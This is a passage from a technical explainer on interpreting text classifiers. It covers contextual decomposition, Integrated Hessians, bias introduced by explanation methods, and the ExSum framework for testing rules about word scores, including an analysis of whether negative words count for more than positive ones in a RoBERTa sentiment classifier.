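If the trouble is that one number per word can't describe a joint effect, one can score groups of words instead. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, did this for LSTMs with a method called contextual decomposition. The user picks a phrase, and the method splits the network's internal state into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves anything else. It updates both parts as the network reads each word:

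1. An LSTM controls what it remembers with gates, which multiply one set of numbers by another. The method first rewrites each gate as a sum of contributions, from the phrase, from the rest of the sentence and from fixed constants. Because the gates are curved functions, it averages over the possible orders of adding the contributions, much as SHAP does.
2. It multiplies out the sums. A product that involves only the phrase and constants counts towards the phrase. Most products that mix the phrase with other words go to the remainder.
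3. At the end of the sentence, the final layer turns the phrase's part into a score. The scale is that of logistic regression, before the conversion to probability.

The phrase "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review, is negative, although "favorite" is a strongly positive word whose weight in a logistic regression on Yelp reviews was in the 93rd percentile. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Four other methods, including deletion and integrated gradients, scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative.

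Deleting "good" from "not good" raised the probability in the earlier example, and deleting "favorite" from "used to be my favorite" may well do the same. A negative deletion score for "favorite" would then be accurate, so the other methods' results are not necessarily failures, as Murdoch and colleagues regard them. Contextual decomposition estimates what the phrase contributes without its surroundings, and deletion measures what a word contributes within them, so describing a reversal requires both.

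Their numerical test has a related weakness. They treated the weights of a logistic regression as a gold standard and compared word scores with them. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the others. On Yelp reviews, contextual decomposition reached 0.52, within the range of the other methods. But logistic regression gives a word the same weight in every sentence. The LSTM can weigh a word differently depending on context, which is presumably part of why it was more accurate on the film reviews (87.2% against 83.2%). A high correlation is therefore better evidence that the scores are plausible than that they are faithful to the LSTM.

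The method also requires someone to choose the phrases. A sentence of 20 words contains 210 phrases of consecutive words, counting single words and the whole sentence. Contextual decomposition also relies on the gates of an LSTM, so extending it to attention is not straightforward, as Janizek and colleagues point out.

Their own method, Integrated Hessians, works with any network whose output changes smoothly. An integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to it a second time and find out how much word *j* contributed to the score of word *i*. For two different features the result is

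$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The second derivative measures how the slope for one feature changes as another feature changes. Each feature also has its own term, Γᵢᵢ, and all the terms add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

The invented "not bad" probabilities show what this adds. The simplest smooth function through all four of them is 0.50 − 0.10*n* − 0.40*b* + 0.80*nb*, where *n* and *b* run from 0 (masked) to 1 (visible). Integrated gradients gives "not" +0.30 and "bad" 0, the same as SHAP. Integrated Hessians splits these scores further:

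| | Own term | Share of the interaction | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| "bad" | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |

The zero for "bad" now appears as two opposing amounts. The own terms can also mislead, since the one for "not" is +0.10 although revealing "not" alone lowers the probability by 0.10. This happens because the method assigns only half of the 0.80 interaction to the pair and adds a quarter to each word's own term. These numbers depend on a convention, just as word scores do.

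Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare two classifiers trained on film reviews. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and its interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A simpler convolutional network classified the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence. Its main interactions were negative, such as between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". In another review, "painfully" and "funny" had a large positive interaction in DistilBERT.

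This extra detail takes more computation and more effort from the reader. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, which don't fit into a line of coloured text, and 1,140 groups of three, which the method doesn't score separately. In a speed test with 500 features and 1,000 inputs, a sampling version of the Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction over subsets of the other features, would have needed an estimated 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians was slower than the other methods when there were few features but scaled better. It relies on second derivatives, which are zero in networks built from ReLU units because these networks consist of flat pieces. Replacing each unit with a smooth approximation solves this without retraining.

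Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation that interaction scores require, for large language models in *SPEX* (2025) and through approximation in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026). Even an exact score that took little computation would apply only to the sentence it was calculated for. For example, "not" and "bad" might interact differently in "not only bad but boring".

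### Preferences that come from the explanation method

So far the scores have varied because the classifier responds differently to different sentences, but the method that computes them can also make them vary. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for this effect by training classifiers on data with nothing to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and assigned the two labels at random. They trained BERT and the more recent ModernBERT on 8,000 such sequences, with ten random starting points for each model and dataset. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance on new sequences.

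They then applied six explanation methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and the PartitionSHAP variant used in ExSum, and recorded which token scored highest in each of 1,000 test sequences. Without a preference for any position, the top token should turn up equally often in all 20 places. They measured the deviation from this on a scale from 0, for a perfectly even spread, to 1. Results for the strings of full stops and commas included:

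| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

With ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the beginning of the sequence. Integrated gradients spread its top scores more evenly across positions, but gave them to full stops more often than to commas. Across the three artificial datasets, ModernBERT generally showed weaker position bias than BERT but stronger bias towards particular tokens.

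If all the methods favour the same word positions, the cause could be the classifier, which may retain patterns from its original training on real text. But the classifier alone can't explain why two methods applied to it favour different positions, so Kamp and colleagues attribute at least part of the bias to the methods. In all six combinations of dataset and model, the method whose preferred positions differed most from the others' was also the furthest from an even spread across positions. Methods can also disagree because they measure different quantities, as SHAP and deletion did for "good", so a method that differs from the others isn't necessarily wrong.

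Two standard tests of faithfulness did not detect the problem. They measure how much the classifier's output changes after removing either the top-scoring token or everything else in the text. The results were close to zero for every method, including the plain gradient, because the output of a classifier that has learned nothing barely changes in either case.

The second experiment used real English sentences, and the classifiers learned almost perfectly to detect whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Each text consisted of three sentences of the same kind, and Kamp and colleagues included all six possible orders, so the top-scoring word would come from each position equally often if position made no difference. For BERT, it came slightly more often from the last sentence, especially in texts without a causal statement. In those texts, the methods also gave their highest scores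 to function words and punctuation more often, because there was no causal verb.

The effects were much smaller on real sentences than on random strings, and neither experiment involved sentiment. The results are still a reason for caution when "memorable" scores higher at the end of one review than at the start of another. Moving the sentence elsewhere in the same review, and also scoring it with a second method, would help show how much of the difference comes from the classifier.

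## Measuring how often a general rule about word scores holds

A word's score depends on the sentence around it and on the method that computes it, so any general rule about positive words will have exceptions. The rule may still be useful if the exceptions are rare. Zhou and colleagues use their ExSum framework to count them in a large set of reviews.

### A rule and its three measures

ExSum counts word occurrences, so "memorable" in two reviews counts twice. Each occurrence *u* has a word score *e*(*u*). A rule consists of two functions. The first, *a*(*u*), is 1 if the rule covers the occurrence and 0 otherwise. The second, *b*(*u*), gives the predicted range for the score.

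In the rule based on "memorable", *a*(*u*) is 1 for words with a human sentiment score above 0.638. The predicted range is always 0.479 to 1, where 0.479 is the unrounded word score of "memorable".

Both functions can also use the rest of the sentence and the classifier's prediction. A rule might cover only words in long sentences, or only words in sentences where the classifier is at most 60% sure. The range can depend on other scores, so someone who believes the first word matters most can write a rule that covers first words and predicts that each scores higher than every other word in its sentence.

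Three measures describe how good a rule is. They are rule coverage (κ), validity (ν) and sharpness (σ):

$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(U)\bigr]$$

$$\nu=\Pr\bigl[e(U)\in b(U)\,\big|\,a(U)=1\bigr]$$

$$\sigma=\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-P_E(b(U))\,\big|\,a(U)=1\bigr]$$

*U* is a word occurrence drawn at random, and the vertical bar restricts the calculation to occurrences that the rule covers. *P*ₑ(*b*) is the share of all word scores, from both covered and uncovered words, that fall in the range *b*.

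In a made-up example, a rule covers four of 20 word occurrences. Three of the four have scores in the predicted range, and so do two of the other 16. The rule's coverage is 4/20, or 20%, and its validity is 3/4, or 75%. Five of the 20 scores lie in the range, so its sharpness is 1 − 5/20, or 75%.

It is easy to do well on one measure by ignoring the others. A rule that covers every word has 100% coverage, whatever it predicts. A rule that predicts a score between −1 and 1 is always right, because every score on this scale falls in that range. A rule that predicts a range where almost no scores fall has a sharpness close to 100%, even if it is nearly always wrong.

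Sharpness also gives a baseline for validity. One minus sharpness is how often the prediction would be right for a score drawn at random from all the words. In the invented example this baseline is 25%, so a validity of 75% means that the rule has picked out words whose scores differ from the rest.

The full definition of sharpness excludes the word's own exact score from the range. Otherwise, when an explanation gives most words a score of exactly zero, any range that included zero would look very wide.

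### Testing the rule based on "memorable"

The rule covers 1.6% of word occurrences in the film reviews. Zhou and colleagues tested it with two ranges:

| Predicted range | Validity | Sharpness | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

Out of 10,000 word occurrences, the rule covers the 160 that are strongly positive words, and only about five of those score as high as "memorable" did. Around 20 of the 10,000 score that high, so by these rounded figures, a reader who expected the classifier's strongest reasons for "positive" to be strongly positive words would be wrong about three quarters of the time.

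Lowering the bottom of the range to −0.01 makes the rule right for nine in ten of the words it covers. But the rule now predicts little more than that strongly positive words don't count noticeably against a positive classification, and neither do 71.4% of all words.

The first version of the rule is arguably too strict to be a fair test of what readers believe. It requires every word more positive than "memorable" to score at least as high, yet the reader noticed "memorable" because it had the highest score in its review. The highest score in a sentence is a poor guide to typical scores, and few readers would expect every positive word to match it. The weaker conclusion that strongly positive words rarely lower the prediction is mostly right, as the second range shows. The 3.1% refutes a claim about how strongly such words count, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they raise or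 lower the prediction.

Stop words are very common function words and punctuation, such as "the" and "of". The rule that they hardly matter often fails, even when it allows any score from −0.05 to 0.05, because only 64% of stop words score within that range. Since stop words make up 47.5% of all occurrences, roughly one word in six in these reviews is a stop word with a score outside that range.

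To reach 90% validity, Zhou and colleagues gave different stop words different score ranges, which on average ran from −0.07 to 0.12. The upper end is a quarter of the score of "memorable". The ranges lean positive because SHAP masks stop words, which makes the sentence ungrammatical, and the classifier tends to rate ungrammatical sentences as more negative. A stop word therefore gets some positive score just for keeping the sentence grammatical.

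### Drawing conclusions from 1, 10 or 30 explanations

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well people would do if they generalised from a few explanations in the usual way. They used the same RoBERTa classifier and SHAP scores, and split the test sentences into 300 for building rules and 1,910 for evaluating them. They derived rules from 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences. One sentence represents a casual look at an explanation, and 30 is already tedious to study by hand.

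They chose the sentences either at random or with LIME's submodular pick. This procedure first gives each word *j* an overall importance, based on the sizes of its scores *W*ᵢⱼ in all the explained texts *i*:

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

It then looks for the set of texts *V* whose explanations together contain the greatest total importance, counting each word once:

$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{word } j \text{ has a nonzero score in some text of } V\bigr]\,I_j$$

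Suppose "good" scores 0.30 in review A and 0.34 in review B, "moving" scores 0.25 in review A, and "dull" scores −0.36 in review C. The importances are √0.64 = 0.8 for "good", 0.5 for "moving" and 0.6 for "dull". The procedure first picks review A, whose words have a total importance of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. It picks review C second, because "good" is already covered and review B would add nothing.

Finding the best possible set takes too long for large collections, so the procedure selects one text at a time, always the one that adds the most to the total. "Submodular" means that a text adds the same or less as the selection grows. For functions with this property, selecting texts this way guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

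The experiment included three ways of generalising from the chosen sentences:

- **Belief-guided** rules start from an expectation. Words more positive than average should have above-average word scores, and stop words should score between −0.05 and 0.05. For stop words, the final range is the average of this expected range and the observed one.
- **Quantile-fitting** rules ignore expectations and predict the range that contains the middle 90% of the observed scores, from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.
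- **Word-level** rules treat every word separately. Each word in the chosen sentences gets its own range, with a margin of 0.03 on both sides of what it scored there.

With a single explanation, validity was low for both ways of choosing sentences. The results also varied widely across five repetitions of the random choice, so two people who each studied one explanation could easily have reached very different rules. With ten explanations, only the stop-word rule with quantile fitting and randomly chosen sentences had a validity above 80%.

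A rough calculation suggests why stop words were easier. If reviews average 20 words, ten of them contain about 95 stop words but only about three words more positive than "memorable", and a single review usually contains none. Suppose someone predicts that the next score will lie between the lowest and the highest of *n* scores seen so far. If the scores vary independently, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1, and the prediction fails only if it comes first or last. The chance of being right is therefore

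$$1-\frac{2}{n+1}=\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With three scores, the chance that the next one falls within their range is 50%, and it takes 19 scores to raise that chance to 90%. At three strongly positive words per ten reviews, collecting 19 scores for this one group of words means reading more than 60 reviews.

Belief-guided rules had low validity overall because the beliefs were often wrong. Real readers seem to rely on beliefs in a similar way, since participants in the *Explanation Navigator* (2026) user study filled the gaps in local explanations with their own assumptions.

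Submodular pick produced a greater variety of words, which helped the word-level rules cover more of the data, but the rules' validity was generally lower than with random choice. A selection that avoids repetition contains too few examples of common words. LIME's developers had obtained better results with submodular pick when the simulated task was to identify which of two classifiers would do worse on new data because it relied on misleading features. Seeing a suspicious word once may be enough to find such a fault, but judging how common the fault is, or how a word usually scores, requires seeing the word often.

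Word-level rules had the highest coverage and validity of the three. But 30 explanations produced more than 500 of these rules, and words with similar meanings had very different ranges. The rules also covered less than 60% of the held-out word occurrences. They were right much less often on new sentences than on the sentences used to build them, where they were always right by construction.

The three procedures only approximate what readers might do. A careful reader could combine them, or notice that ten reviews contain too few positive words to support a rule.

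### Combining rules into a description of the classifier

Each rule covers only one kind of word, so describing the whole classifier takes several rules. Two rules may cover the same word but predict different ranges for its score. Zhou and colleagues provide two ways to resolve such conflicts.

In precedence mode, the higher-ranked rule applies wherever two rules overlap. For example, if a rule for positive adjectives ranks above a rule for positive words in general, the general rule applies only to positive words that aren't adjectives. Adding a final rule for all remaining words brings the coverage to 100%.

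In intersection mode, the score of a word that both rules cover must fall in both ranges. If verbs should score between −0.4 and 0.4 and strongly positive words between 0.3 and 1, a strongly positive verb should score between 0.3 and 0.4. This can make predictions very precise, but if the two ranges don't overlap, no score counts as correct. Neither of the paper's two case studies needed intersection mode.

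According to the *ExSum Package Documentation*, the user can choose a range by setting a target, such as a validity of at least 90%, and having the program move one end of the range in small steps until the rule meets the target. The program also shows how the combined result would change without a particular rule, which helps the user decide whether to keep it.

The finished set for the film reviews has nine rules: five for positive and negative words, one for negation, and three for the remaining groups in this table.

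| Rule | Coverage | Validity | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | 47.5% | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| Words with zero sentiment | 17.1% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| Names of people | 2.4% | 90.9% | 71.6% |
| All nine rules, on the 300 sentences used to build them | 100% | 90.7% | 73.9% |
| All nine rules, on the 1,910 held-out sentences | 100% | 89.4% | 73.8% |

The validity figures are all close to 90% because that was the target. The rules differ in their chance levels. For words with zero sentiment, the rule is right 90% of the time, but its range is so wide that it would be right for 84.4% of scores drawn at random. Knowing that a word has no sentiment therefore reveals very little about its score.

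The nine rules together are right for 89.4% of word occurrences in new sentences, while random matching would be right for about 74%, which Zhou and colleagues round to 75%. That is a real improvement, but Zhou and colleagues describe it as only a crude understanding that misses many subtleties. The small drop from 90.7% to 89.4% is good evidence that the rules don't just fit peculiarities of the 300 sentences.

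The comparison with ordinary practice partly reflects the amount of data, since the nine rules draw on 300 sentences and the informal rules on at most 30. The word-level rules offered a similar trade-off between validity and sharpness for the words they covered, but the nine rules cover every word, and a person can read and remember them.

A second case study differed from the first in its data, classifier and explanation method. It used LIME to explain the predictions of a BERT classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Eleven rules built from 500 examples reached a validity of 90.0% on about 40,000 held-out examples, compared with a chance level of 70.9%.

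One of these rules shows how a range that isn't fixed can be useful. If a word appears in both questions, its score in one should be close to its score in the other. Reaching 90% validity required a margin of 0.07 on either side when the classifier judged that the questions differ in meaning, and 0.18 when it judged that they mean the same.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also gave each word a range around its own average score and adjusted the widths to give nearly the same sharpness. This produced more than 2,000 rules, which had a validity of 90.8% on the data used to build them. On new data, validity fell to 84.4% and coverage to 82.3%. Learning each word's typical score was less reliable than using a few rules about kinds of words, at least in a task where a word's effect depends on whether it has a match.

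### Human choices and faulty scores

Someone has to think of, define and adjust each rule, which Zewe reports can take hours. Zewe also reports that the lead author sees a role for AI assistance but wants people to stay involved because they have to understand the result. The rules are specific to one classifier, one dataset and one explanation method, and retraining the classifier could make them out of date.

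The result also depends on which properties of words are available. In the film-review study, each word came with a human sentiment score, its part of speech, whether it is a name, its grammatical role in the sentence and its frequency. Low sharpness can mean that the classifier treats similar words erratically, or that nobody has found the property that separates them. If a rule for positive words covers "good" both in "a good film" and in "not good", it needs a wide range. A separate rule for words after "not" might allow two narrow ranges instead. ExSum permits such a rule, but a person has to think of it. The sharpness of a finished set of rules is therefore better read as a measure of how much its writers have understood than as a limit on how regular the classifier is.

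ExSum takes the word scores as given, so any error in them affects the rules. For example, the positive tilt for stop words comes partly from masking. According to *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), the choice between scoring whole words and scoring the fragments that modern language models split them into can also significantly change how faithful the scores are, as can the choice of baseline. A set of ExSum rules describes the classifier under one combination of such choices.

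Approximation adds another kind of error. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) presents a way to calculate SHAP scores almost exactly for a special family of models, which can be used to check the usual approximations. With 1,000 samples per text, the typical error for the worst-estimated word in a text was 10% to 43% of the text's largest score for KernelSHAP, a common variant, and 16% to 84% for another variant, SamplingSHAP, depending on the collection. The test didn't cover RoBERTa or the PartitionSHAP variant that ExSum used. Still, in a review where the highest score is 0.48, an error of 10% to 43% would be about 0.05 to 0.21, which could push a stop word out of the range from −0.05 to 0.05 even if its true score were zero.

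Random errors of this kind make the classifier look less regular than it is, because the ranges have to be wider to reach the same validity. Systematic errors are harder to notice, since a rule can have a high validity for scores that are all wrong in the same way. Testing the finished rules on scores from a second method is one safeguard, though the two methods may disagree even if both work as intended. In *From large language models to small logic programs* (2024), Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compared local explanation methods on a wide variety of text classification tasks and found that most of them correlated only loosely with each other.

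### Later methods that write the rules automatically

Since 2022, most related work has tried to automate the writing of rules. Agiollo and colleagues combine the output of disagreeing explanation methods into a small logic program that imitates the language model's classifications. In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) look for sets of features that local explanations repeatedly mark as important together and turn these into decision rules. Their method can choose among several explanation methods, but it is for tabular data, where each column has a fixed meaning, and text has no such columns.

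*DISCO* (2024) argues that recent methods for combining local explanations into rules don't suit language, because they rely on single terms and can't establish causes. The objection about single terms also applies to the nine film-review rules, which group words by properties of the individual word, although the ExSum format allows conditions on the whole sentence. The objection about causes is harder to answer, because a valid rule predicts a word's score, not what the classifier would do if someone replaced the word.

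*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) applies the idea to large language models that assess texts. Each local explanation lists the concepts that support a decision and those that count against it. An algorithm called GloVE links these concepts in a graph, then combines and verifies them to produce a general description. Keeping both lists shows which concepts were outweighed in each decision, information that a range of scores loses.

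Nobody knows how RoBERTa actually makes its predictions, so none of ExSum's measures can show whether a rule describes that process correctly. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) avoids this problem by giving several language models a known behaviour and checking whether automatic methods recover the rule behind it. Its own method, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP scores from many inputs to decide which features to build rules from, then removes unnecessary rules. RuleSHAP recovered the exact rule more often than the other rule-extraction methods and produced fewer rules. These rules concern numerical descriptions of topics and answers, so the result doesn't apply directly to sentiment words, but a sentiment classifier trained to respond to a chosen word could be tested in the same way.

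*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses another useful check. It randomly splits the images that show a certain model behaviour into two halves and compares the most frequent explanations in each. In most cases the explanations remained stable, far more than chance would explain. For film reviews, two people could each write rules from a separate half of the sentences. The difference between their ranges would show how much the description depends on the sample and on the person writing it.

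No published study appears to have repeated the film-review test on a newer language model, so the percentages for "memorable" and the stop words apply to a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Repeating the test wouldn't require a new framework, because the public ExSum software works with any two-category classifier as long as the user supplies the words, their properties, their scores and the predicted probabilities.

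## Whether negative words count for more than positive ones

Five of the nine film-review rules concern positive and negative words, and the negative ones turned out not to be a mirror image of the positive ones. The researchers were surprised, Zewe reports, that negative words tended to make "more pointed and sharper" contributions to the classifier's decisions. This could mean several things:

| What "negative words dominate" could mean | How to check it |
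|---|---|
| They have larger scores | Compare the average size of the scores of equally strong negative and positive words |
| Their sign is more reliable | Compare how often negative words score below zero with how often positive words score above it |
| Their scores are easier to predict | Compare how narrow a range can be and still contain 90% of each group's scores |
| They win when both kinds occur together | See which way the classifier decides when equally strong words of both kinds appear in one sentence |

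Negative words can score more consistently than positive words without having larger scores. Suppose five positive words score 0.00, 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and five negative words score −0.10, −0.12, −0.14, −0.16 and −0.18. The negative words have the expected sign more reliably and their scores vary much less, but the positive words' scores are on average more than twice as large in absolute value (0.32 against 0.14).

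Psychologists make a similar distinction when they study how people weigh good and bad. In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, Rozin and Royzman use "potency" for the greater strength of a negative event on its own, and "dominance" for cases where a combination of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. For example, potency could make losing $100 feel as bad as winning $150 feels good. The two together should then feel neutral, so if they still feel bad, the difference is due to dominance.

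Negative words can therefore outweigh positive ones in a classifier without showing dominance in this sense. In the additive classifier described earlier, "memorable" had a weight of 1 and "forgettable" a weight of −2.5, so together they add −1.5 to a review's score. That total is negative only because the weight of "forgettable" is larger in absolute value. Dominance would require an interaction between the two words that lowers the total further, and an additive classifier has no interactions.

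Both kinds of comparison need positive and negative words of equal strength. Rozin and Royzman regard matching strength as the main difficulty in arguing for a negativity bias, because few things can be measured on a scale as clear as money. The review data include human sentiment scores, but a word rated −0.638 is as strong as "memorable", rated +0.638, only if the raters used both halves of the scale in the same way.

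ExSum measured how reliable the scores' signs were and how predictable the scores were. It didn't measure their average size, and none of the nine rules covers sentences that contain both positive and negative words.

### The rules for sentiment words and negation

Zhou and colleagues aimed for a validity of about 90% and looked for the narrowest ranges that achieved it:

| Words | Predicted range | Validity | Sharpness |
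|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 89.9% | 71.4% |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 91.7% | 31.4% |
| Negation words | −1 to 0.002 | 89.5% | 65.1% |

About nine in ten strong words, whether positive or negative, move the prediction in the expected direction, so their signs are about equally reliable. It is hard to tell from the ranges how strongly the words affect the prediction, because a strongly positive word may score anything from 0.01, which is almost no effect, to the maximum.

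Both ranges for weak words cross zero, so a word that people rate as mildly positive can lower the probability of "positive", and a mildly negative word can raise it. The rule for weakly positive words has to allow scores down to −0.11, while the rule for weakly negative words only has to allow scores up to 0.05, so weakly positive words can deviate further from their expected direction. Zhou and colleagues could not find a pattern in these exceptions.

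Negation words such as "not", "n't", "no" and "nothing" nearly always scored negative, regardless of the sentiment of the word they modified or of the review. To lift the validity from 89.5% to the 90% target, Zhou and colleagues would have had to raise the upper limit from 0.002 to 0.1, which suggests that most of the exceptions were clearly positive, with scores of around 0.1 or more. Phrases like "not bad", in which "not" turns criticism into praise, might account for some of them.

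A classifier that treats negation as negative in itself will misread some praise. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), which compares older and newer sentiment classifiers, gives the example of "not without its advantage", which the classifiers often labelled negative. Their error rate was 16.8% on reviews with complex negation and 7.9% on standard reviews.

However, the negation rule is not evidence about negative sentiment words, because "not" has no sentiment of its own. A classifier could count "not" toward a negative prediction while giving "dull" and "charming" equal weight.

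### What the sharpness figures show

The negative rules are much sharper than the positive ones. Zhou and colleagues take this to suggest that the classifier treats a negative word as stronger evidence for "negative" than a positive word is for "positive".

For strong words outside the adjective rule, the sharpness figures don't support that conclusion. Sharpness depends on the share of all word scores in the data that fall inside the predicted range. The ranges from 0.01 to 1 and from −1 to −0.01 mirror each other, so the gap between 40.0% and 71.4% can only come from how scores are distributed across all words. From the paper's figures, about 60% of all word scores lie above 0.01 and about 29% lie below −0.01. A rule about words beginning with "s" would have nearly the same sharpness if it predicted the same range.

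Negative words stand out more than positive ones because most other words lean slightly positive. Strongly negative words other than adjectives score below −0.01 in 89.9% of cases, about three times the rate for words in general, while strongly positive words score above 0.01 only about one and a half times as often as words in general. This difference is useful for guessing a word's score, but it doesn't show that "dull" moves the prediction further than "charming" does.

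The same arithmetic works for the other rules, and it shows where the lean comes from:

| Distance from zero | Share of all scores on the negative side | Share of all scores on the positive side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28.6% below −0.01 | 60.0% above 0.01 |
| About 0.05 | About 16% below −0.06 | 31.4% above 0.05 |
| About 0.1 | 11.3% below −0.11 | 11% above 0.10 |

Positive scores between about 0.01 and 0.1 are nearly three times as common as negative scores of the same size (about 49% of all scores against 17%), but beyond about 0.1, positive and negative scores are nearly equally common. If Zhou and colleagues had compared matching positive and negative ranges that started at 0.1 instead of 0.01, the gap in sharpness would have almost disappeared.

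### The stricter limit for negative adjectives

The limit of −0.06 is better evidence of an asymmetry because it comes from the adjectives' own scores. About nine in ten strongly negative adjectives scored −0.06 or lower. Zhou and colleagues looked for a similar improvement among positive adjectives and didn't find one, so they gave positive adjectives no rule of their own. This comparison doesn't depend on the scores of stop words.

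These limits describe only the weakest tenth of each group. In the invented example at the start of this section, all the negative words would meet a limit of −0.06 and one of the five positive words would miss a limit of 0.06, although the positive scores were much larger on average. The stricter limit shows that strongly negative adjectives rarely have a negligible effect, but not that they typically have a greater effect than positive adjectives.

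The difference may also be small. The 0.06 figure is about an eighth of the 0.48 that "memorable" scored on the same scale. There is no published limit for positive adjectives, so it is unclear whether theirs would be close to 0.06 (say, 0.05) or much lower (say, 0.01).

The rule is also based on a modest number of words. If reviews average 20 words, as assumed earlier, the 300 sentences contain about 190 strongly negative adjectives, so the 91.6% has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. Zhou and colleagues noticed the pattern while exploring those same sentences. The held-out test supports the nine rules as a set, but testing this one comparison on the other 1,910 sentences would be more convincing.

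Finally, the negative words may be stronger than the positive ones to begin with. In the rules' coverage figures, strong words make up about 44% of the negative words but only about 25% of the positive ones. That could reflect how people write or where Zhou and colleagues drew the line between strong and weak. Comparing positive adjectives that people scored between 0.6 and 0.7 with negative ones scored between −0.6 and −0.7, for example, would control for this difference to the extent that the human scores capture strength.

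### The grammaticality bias

Many of the small positive scores belong to stop words, because masking one can make the sentence ungrammatical, which lowers the predicted probability that it is positive. Suppose a classifier gives "It is a dull film" a 0.10 probability of being positive, but only 0.07 when "is" is masked. "Is" then has a deletion score of +0.03, although it expresses no praise. Zhou and colleagues call this a grammaticality bias.

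Independent evidence suggests that removing words makes text look unusual to a language model. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) compared the model's internal representations of normal and altered texts. Texts with single words removed were about twice as far from normal text as texts with whole sentences removed (a distance of 8.6 against 4.1). A simple classifier could also tell word-removed texts from the originals more easily than sentence-removed ones. This supports only half of the explanation, since text can look unusual without looking negative.

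The positive lean could also come from the score the classifier happens to give the fully masked sentence, regardless of grammar. Suppose that score is 0.20. SHAP's word scores must add up to the difference between the review's rating and this baseline, so they total +0.78 for a positive review rated 0.98 and −0.18 for a negative review rated 0.02. With equal numbers of both, the average total is +0.30, so the scores would lean positive even if the classifier ignored grammar. Testing the classifier on unmasked neutral sentences with ordinary grammatical mistakes could help distinguish the two causes.

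Either cause could produce the gap in sharpness. Suppose scores were symmetrical, with 44% above 0.01 and 44% below −0.01. Both the positive and negative ranges would then have a sharpness of 56%. If a small upward shift turned a third of the negative scores into positive ones, about 59% would lie above 0.01 and 29% below −0.01. The sharpness would then be 41% for the positive range and 71% for the negative range, almost exactly as in the real data. Stop words make up nearly half of all occurrences, so they could account for the entire change even if the scores of sentiment words stayed the same.

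A general upward shift can't explain the stricter limit for negative adjectives, because it would move their scores closer to zero and those of positive adjectives further from it. Adding 0.03 to every score would change a negative adjective's −0.08 to −0.05, which misses the limit, and a positive adjective's 0.05 to 0.08, which would meet the equivalent positive limit. If the adjective scores contain such a shift, the classifier's underlying asymmetry is larger than the published one.

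Grammar might explain why negative adjectives could have a stricter limit than other negative words. Many sentences remain grammatical without an adjective, as when "a dull film" becomes "a film", but few do without a verb. Negative verbs would then have their scores pushed up more than negative adjectives, bringing them closer to zero. Grammar doesn't explain the difference between negative and positive adjectives, because "dull" in "a dull film" and "charming" in "a charming film" are the same part of the sentence.

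### Why negative words might be better evidence

Suppose one positive word occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, and one negative word occurs in 10% of negative reviews and 2% of positive ones. The positive word doubles the odds that a review is positive, while the negative word multiplies the odds that a review is negative by five. A classifier trained on these reviews should therefore give the negative word more weight. Several explanations of the asymmetry are reasons why real reviews might show this pattern.

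Yilun Zhou, ExSum's lead author, suggested to Zewe that one reason may be that reviewers are trying to be polite when they criticise a film. If critics mix praise with their objections, positive words appear in both positive and negative reviews and so are less informative, while openly negative words remain a clear sign of a negative review.

Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, counted positive and negative words in reviews of restaurants, hotels, films, products and research papers. Even negative reviews contained more positive words than negative ones. The difference was statistically significant in every collection except the Stanford film-review data, the source of the sentences used in ExSum. The politeness explanation therefore has the least support in the data it is meant to explain. Word counts also don't show why people chose the words, and Aithal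 and Tan mention politeness as only one possible motive for indirect criticism.

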